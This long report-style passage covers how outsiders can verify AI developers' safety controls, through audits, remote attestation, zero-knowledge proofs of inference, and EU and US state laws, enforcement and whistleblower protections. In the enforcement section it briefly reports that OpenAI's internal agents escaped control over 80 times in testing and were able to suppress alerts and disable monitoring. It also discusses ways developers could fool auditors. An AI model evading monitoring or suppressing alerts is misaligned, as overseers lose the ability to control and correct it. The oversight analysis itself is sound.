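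Planted requests also let the auditor check the developer's honesty. The auditor knows when it sent all 520, so each one should appear in the servers' records at the right time. If the developer had deleted a random 1% of traffic from those records before handing them over, the chance that all 520 would remain is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%. Planted requests wouldn't reveal a product that the developer had hidden altogether, because the auditor would have sent none to it, so the list of products should come from billing and network records and not from the team that runs the classifier.

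Daily hashes reveal changes made between visits. Suppose engineers raise the classifier's threshold on 12 February to reduce false alarms and restore it on 20 March, a week before the auditor arrives. An auditor who compared only the January and late March settings would find them identical. The hashes would show two changes, and the auditor could ask for the reasons, the approvals and any test results. The auditor would also examine the results of planted requests from those five weeks separately, because a six-month average could hide a poor result.

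Some changes should trigger an extra review before the next visit. A new model, a new product or a large customer's exemption from data retention could make the January findings obsolete. The developer would have to report such changes within a few days. Until the auditor had examined them, the published findings would cover only the old arrangement.

This plan would go well beyond AAL-1 for the one control it covers, but a determined developer could still deceive the auditor. The developer computes the daily hashes, so it could send the hash of an approved classifier while running another. During the unannounced visit, the auditor could choose several servers at random and compute the hashes there, which would make the fraud riskier. Between visits, the auditor would still rely on the developer's word about what its servers were running.

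## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what is running

In remote attestation, a server's chip signs a statement of what the server is running. Between an auditor's visits, this statement could replace the developer's word, though outsiders have to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, but it takes far more computation. Both methods can keep a model's weights secret, so developers of closed models could use them.

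### Remote attestation step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied remote attestation to a deployment control. They considered a developer who advertises an open-source guardrail, a filter on an AI agent's inputs, actions and replies, but might skip it or quietly alter it. The agent itself, including its system prompt, stays secret. Their method works as follows:

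1. The developer loads a program containing the guardrail into a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called the measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement. The program then loads the private agent and passes its messages through the guardrail.
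3. When the agent replies, the program computes another hash from the request and the reply. The hardware puts both hashes into a document and signs it with a key that the developer can't extract.
4. The user checks the signature against the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measurement with one computed from the published code. The user also hashes the request and reply to confirm that the document belongs to this conversation.

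If everything matches, the published program handled that request. Jin and colleagues simulated a developer who altered the guardrail (10 trials), the signed document (100 trials) or the reply (100 trials), and the checks detected every alteration. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run than on an ordinary server, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much to rent, though that meant 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

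The experiment also shows that outsiders have to read an attestation narrowly. The program reached its content filter, the classifier Llama Guard 3, through the marketplace OpenRouter. The signed document therefore proved that the program had sent the text to OpenRouter, but not that Llama Guard 3 had read it. To prove that too, someone would have to run the classifier in an enclave.

### Including a prompt, a filter or a test result

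A developer could store its system prompt inside the measured program, so that changing one word would change the measurement. It would have to publish the prompt for users to compute the measurement themselves. Alternatively, the measured program could load the prompt later and add the prompt's hash to the signed document. The developer could then show the prompt only to an auditor, and users could check that the hash matched the one the auditor had approved. If Grok had run under either arrangement in July 2025, outsiders could have seen that its prompt didn't match the published text.

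*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used hashes to link a model's test results to the service people use. The auditor loads the test into an enclave and the developer loads the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Before another enclave serves the model, it checks that the model's hash matches the published one. Each reply comes with a signed document linking it to the model, the score and the prompt. Carly Tryens of the auditing institute AVERI sees enclaves as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

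This arrangement could have settled which version of GPT-5.5 the UK AI Security Institute's results applied to, if the hashes covered the filters as well as the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves required them to run the model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper says it cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure matches the paper's price for ordinary processors without an enclave. The listed price per 100,000 tokens is $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48.

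Newer chips remove most of this slowdown. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports a test of Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. Running the model in an enclave reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates. The largest models need many GPUs, so this single-GPU result doesn't establish how much attestation would slow them down.

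### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used remote attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac and is meant to keep users' data private, even from Apple. Before the launch, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version and to have devices send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). The device therefore checks the server automatically and withholds the request if the check fails.

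Apple lists the software in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones unnoticed. Such logs usually compute each new hash partly from earlier entries, so changing an old entry means the later hashes no longer match. A hash on an ordinary web page offers less protection, because the developer could replace it later or show one visitor a different one. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on their own Macs.

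Measuring software at start-up is of little use if an engineer can change it afterwards. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore rules out any privileged access that would let staff bypass the protections or load extra software, even during an outage.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple said the protections would reach full strength gradually during a summer preview, so the announcement alone doesn't show that they have.

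Apple's privacy rules would make it hard for a developer to monitor misuse. Private Cloud Compute doesn't retain conversations, and no one at Apple can read them, so staff couldn't review a suspicious one. A developer that wanted both privacy and monitoring could have the measured program release only flagged conversations to reviewers. Outsiders could then read the code that decides what to release.

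### Other AI services

Google and Anthropic have described related systems that give outsiders less to check. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review by the consultancy noze, quotes Google's account of Private AI Compute, in which machines get credentials only after their attestations match "internal reference values". An outsider who doesn't have those values can't make the comparison. Anthropic has described a chain of trust in which only attested software may use the keys that decrypt sensitive data. According to noze, Anthropic called its June 2025 document "just a sketch" of its research.

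The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concludes that users cannot yet fully verify any of these services. Some smaller hosts of open models disclose more than the large companies. amiller's May 2026 review, *Is private inference real yet?*, found that NEAR AI recorded every change to its software's measurement on a public blockchain.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

For a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a single commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later switch to different weights without changing it. With each reply, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

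It may seem that checking such a claim would require running the model again. A simpler problem shows why it doesn't. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a table of weights W by a table of inputs X to get Y. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

Y × r = W × (X × r)

This takes much less computation because it multiplies tables by lists instead of by other tables. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Full proof systems apply related random checks to every step of the model and use the commitment in place of W, so the checker never needs the weights. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, which keeps the developer from choosing convenient ones.

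The table compares three systems. The figures for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

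| System | Model | Cost of proving | Size and checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB, 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as inference | 135 MiB, 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 110 tokens a second, 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference | 19 MB, 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |

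MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* put the slowdown from such proofs at several orders of magnitude, but this is no longer true of the fastest systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, the same number would take about nine seconds. Proving on ordinary processors remains slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a tiny model by current standards. A start-up called Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze found nothing that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

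### What FlashProve proves

A FlashProve proof covers less than a whole conversation. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a long system prompt could fill by itself. By default, according to Solberg, each proof checks only one token, the model's most probable next token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't detect when a provider cuts a reply short, whereas Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops.

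The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only integers, because ordinary inference rounds fractions slightly differently on different machines. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from conventional inference matched the integer version's first choice at every token. This result is to be expected from an honest provider. Solberg cites disagreement on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about 0.09% of the time (0.932¹⁰⁰).

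A developer therefore can't generate replies in the ordinary way and later prove an exact match. It would have to serve the integer version, which may be less accurate. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. But on two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

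The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the software is error-free. The FlashProve team verified the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks proofs. But Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may differ, and the team doesn't promise that they match.

UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports no current plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other laboratory. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor for commercial APIs. With FlashProve, the developer must make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. The successor removes this limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

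### Proving a random sample

Proving every reply would take 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time, which is hardly practical for a large service, but a developer could prove a random sample. It would first publish a hash of every request and reply, so that it couldn't change them later. An outsider would then choose at random which replies the developer had to prove. If the developer had used another model for 1% of replies, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it.

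At an estimated 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, 300 Sable proofs would cost about $19. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A developer supplying 300 proofs a day would reach that number in 67 days. If a system hid the weights and needed as much computation per proof as FlashProve, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time.

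Some methods need less computation but provide weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a provider that commits to all of a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals a few for checking. Each check also reveals some of the weights, a drawback for closed models. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes TOPLOC, which records fingerprints of the internal values and can detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker needs the model, so TOPLOC would suit an auditor with access to the weights. In *AEX* (2026), the provider signs a statement linking a request to its reply. A customer could use the statement to show what the provider sent, but not which model or filter the provider used.

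### From one request to all traffic

Suppose the hypothetical developer that claims to monitor all traffic for biological misuse runs its classifier in an enclave and publishes the code. This would be strong evidence that the control exists and matches its description, because readers could see exactly what the developer means by "monitor". A transparency log and a fresh attestation with every reply would also show when the control changed. A zero-knowledge proof could do the same for the model, and for the classifier too if the developer proved that computation separately.

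It is harder to prove that the classifier runs on every request. An attestation covers one request, and the developer could send others to a server without the classifier. Apple's devices solve this problem for their owners by sending requests only to verified servers, which works because the owners want the protection. A user seeking help with a pathogen would prefer a server without the classifier and has no reason to report it.

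A developer could cover everyone by encrypting the weights and releasing the decryption key only to enclaves whose measurement includes the classifier. Anthropic's sketch uses a similar rule to protect data. Outsiders would still need assurance that the developer kept no other usable copy of the weights, but developers normally need such a copy for research. An independent keyholder could control the copies on customer-facing servers, but someone would have to inspect the company to find any others.

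Proof that a classifier ran doesn't show that it works. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The unsafe material it missed could still come with a valid attestation. Publishing the guardrail also lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it, so the researchers warn against treating their method as proof of safety. They suggest that users demand guardrails tested by the research community.

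The measurement doesn't cover decisions by people. An enclave can show that a program put an alert in a queue, but an auditor still has to find out whether staff read it and acted. An enclave can also confirm that a customer's account is marked for a restricted access tier, but not that whoever approved the account checked the customer's identity honestly.

### The chip maker and the readers of the code

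Remote attestation moves trust from the developer to the company that makes or runs the secure hardware. Jin and colleagues had to trust Amazon, for example. If a developer also designs the chips and operates the data centre, outsiders gain much less independence. Apple partly addresses this problem by requiring two independent vendors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, but acknowledge that a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the secret model or test.

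Physical access is another weakness. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protections it claims for the H100, according to noze. This matters more here than for a customer guarding against ordinary hackers, because the developer being checked may own the machines.

Someone also has to read the published code. The amiller review found that one group of models on the service RedPill ran from a software image that gave the operator remote login access. The measured start-up script enabled this access, so a user who only compared hashes would have accepted the image. The reviewer found the problem by reading what the hash covered. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts that the security firm Trail of Bits, in a review of Meta's Private Processing, found a flaw that could have let a malicious server identify users.

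Few users will do this kind of work themselves. Apple pays others to do it, with rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. An AI developer could offer similar rewards for finding ways to bypass its monitor, if its rules let researchers try. But customers can't add an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof themselves, so they depend on the developer choosing to build one into the service.

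## Legal duties, regulators and whistleblowers

Unlike customers, governments can force a developer to prove what it says about its controls. A law may require the developer to publish an account of its controls, or it may give somebody the right to see the evidence behind that account. Such rights are still rare. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand a developer's records and evaluate its models. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give a private auditor access to their records every year. California and New York mainly require developers to publish accounts of their controls, although both also penalise false statements.

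| Law | Start | Who is covered | What the developer must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Documents, answers and model access on demand | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
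| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | The same as in California | The same as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What EU officials can demand

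Before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission's AI Office can now start with a formal request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source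 code. The office can also order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

A developer's reply is still a self-attestation, but the AI Office chooses the questions, and the developer can be fined for a misleading answer. An official could ask the hypothetical developer that monitors for biological misuse how many requests each product answered in each hour of March, and how many of those the classifier screened. To check how staff handled the monitor's alerts, the office would have to ask for the review records, because evaluating the model wouldn't show this.

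The office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets. One, about safety and security, covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead describes the Commission as reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, the number of developers that had to answer questions about monitoring is unknown and could be much smaller than 30.

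Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission at first wouldn't name the recipients of its information requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Arab48 points out that a request doesn't establish that a company broke the law. Unless the Commission publishes the replies or acts on them, other outsiders learn only that it requested information.

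According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, which would reduce its dependence on developers' own tests. Arab48 reports that models released before August 2025 have a transition period, so officials' powers over a product may depend on which model the product uses.

### Publication in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators to assess whether they work. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

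The required contents do not mention access tiers, fine-tuning gates, monitoring of customers or system prompts, so these controls matter under SB 53 only if the developer's framework relies on them. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A filter against ordinary fraud would not address a catastrophic risk under this definition.

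A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running a classifier on every request, but an unnoticed fault causes a tenth of requests to skip it. The developer could probably defend its public statements as honest mistakes. But the good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse the failure to comply with the framework.

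SB 53 gives nobody a specific right to inspect the control, but it requires developers that redact a published document to describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reasons for it allow. They must also keep the redacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for the state's Attorney General, who can investigate companies under other laws and who alone can sue for SB 53's penalties.

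An earlier draft of California's law included yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. A later Assembly analysis records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Certification was optional, so a developer could have avoided scrutiny by not applying. A third bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 passed in 2025.

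New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical, apart from the Illinois audit. When New York's governor announced the law in December 2025, her office said the state's Attorney General could bring cases, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

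### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

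The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

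The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Since the law requires the developer to comply with its own framework, the auditor should have to check that the promised safeguards are operating, not just that the framework exists. If the developer promised in its framework to monitor all traffic, the auditor could compare the servers' records with the classifier's log, as in the six-month audit plan described earlier.

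The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have no settled standard for deciding how much misuse a classifier must catch. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same control.

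Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for removal allow, but the two offices may still have to decide whether to investigate without seeing the most important passages. If the state had a routine right to the full report, it could check the developer's reasons for the redactions without publishing any secrets.

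The auditor depends on what the developer chose to promise, as does an assessor who tests a developer's published claims. If a developer promised only proportionate checks on fine-tuning in its framework, the auditor would have little to test.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against conduct such as deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

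OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. The allegation came from a private group and was not an official finding. Still, the Midas Project could make its case from documents that OpenAI had published, so the duty to publish gave outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct. Outsiders couldn't have used such a comparison to find a control that was failing out of public view.

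Officials have mostly relied on older laws about deception. Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI and said it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can compel companies to produce records, but an investigation isn't an accusation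 that any of them broke the law.

California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither of them under SB 53. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, includes an allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that OpenAI's conduct amounted to a public nuisance.

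Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on either claim.

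The complaint cites OpenAI's own report to Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still important because an official inquiry can obtain totals that a company might never publish on a transparency page. However, the reported allegations concern testing and internal agents, so the suit may reveal little about how OpenAI controls its customers' use of its models.

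Illinois can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to hire an auditor, but nobody can do so under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company might still be sued for deception if it falsely claimed in public to be keeping its promises under the accord.

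### What employees may report, and to whom

An engineer may know that a monitor was off for a week even if no customer or auditor could tell. Current and former OpenAI employees argued in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks. The California State Assembly cited the letter in its analysis of an earlier safety bill.

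SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or who report that the developer has violated the law. Developers may not prevent these reports or retaliate against employees for making them. An employee with good reason to think that the company lied about following its framework can therefore report the lie without showing that anyone was in danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

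SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Amendments removed contractors from the bill, so a contractor who reviews flagged conversations would get no protection under SB 53.

SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it wouldn't protect an engineer who told a METR researcher that a filter had failed, even if it would protect the same report to the Attorney General.

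Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list but leaves out the auditor its law requires. The state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This may help employees who speak to an auditor, but naming the auditor in the list would remove any doubt that they are protected. In the EU, people can report suspected breaches confidentially through an official Whistleblower Tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

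### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with that person. OpenAI fired them a week later.

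OpenAI denies that it fired the researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, it cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their open letter, but didn't explain the breach.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied leaking intellectual property. The researchers' letter says he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according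 to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but so might anyone who regularly discusses sensitive subjects. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell that evaluator something the company had forbidden them to share. OpenAI could make its account more credible by letting an independent person examine the evidence and report whether there was a breach, without revealing the model designs.

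SB 53 probably wouldn't protect whatever the researchers told METR, but it might protect warnings they gave their superiors. If they sued under it, they would have to show that protected warnings contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The dismissals could make outside reviews less informative even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired are likely to say less to the next evaluator. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. A written list of subjects that employees may not discuss would help. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures,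 according to Hindustan Times.

### Whether legal risk makes a developer's word credible

Developers can argue that the law makes their statements more trustworthy. A company that lies about a control risks a lawsuit and gives its employees something they can report to the authorities, so its lawyers have reason to check a claim before it goes on the website. This is a good argument when the claim is precise and many employees could contradict it.

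A fine deters false statements less when they are hard to detect. Suppose a review team costs $5 million a year, and a developer that secretly disbanded it would have a 10% chance of being caught. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the fine would be less than the cost of the team. The fine alone wouldn't keep the developer honest, though its reputation and the risk of further lawsuits might.

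The maximum fines also vary widely relative to revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, a maximum fine of $1 million equals about 13 minutes' revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected EU fine could be as high as $120 million, far more than the review team costs.

In its suit against OpenAI, California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the penalties depend on how the court counts violations. A defendant would owe $200,000 for eighty violations and $2.5 billion for a million. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away profits from any misconduct, which could matter more than the penalties.

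Liability can also encourage vague statements like xAI's "may use". OpenAI, for example, could answer the Midas Project partly by pointing to ambiguous wording in its own framework. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Being candid is risky too, since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

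Legislators could limit this effect by specifying the figures a developer must report, such as the share of each product's requests that its monitor read and the number of hours the monitor was down. They could also set lower penalties for faults that a developer finds and reports promptly than for faults it conceals, so its lawyers would have less reason to advise silence.
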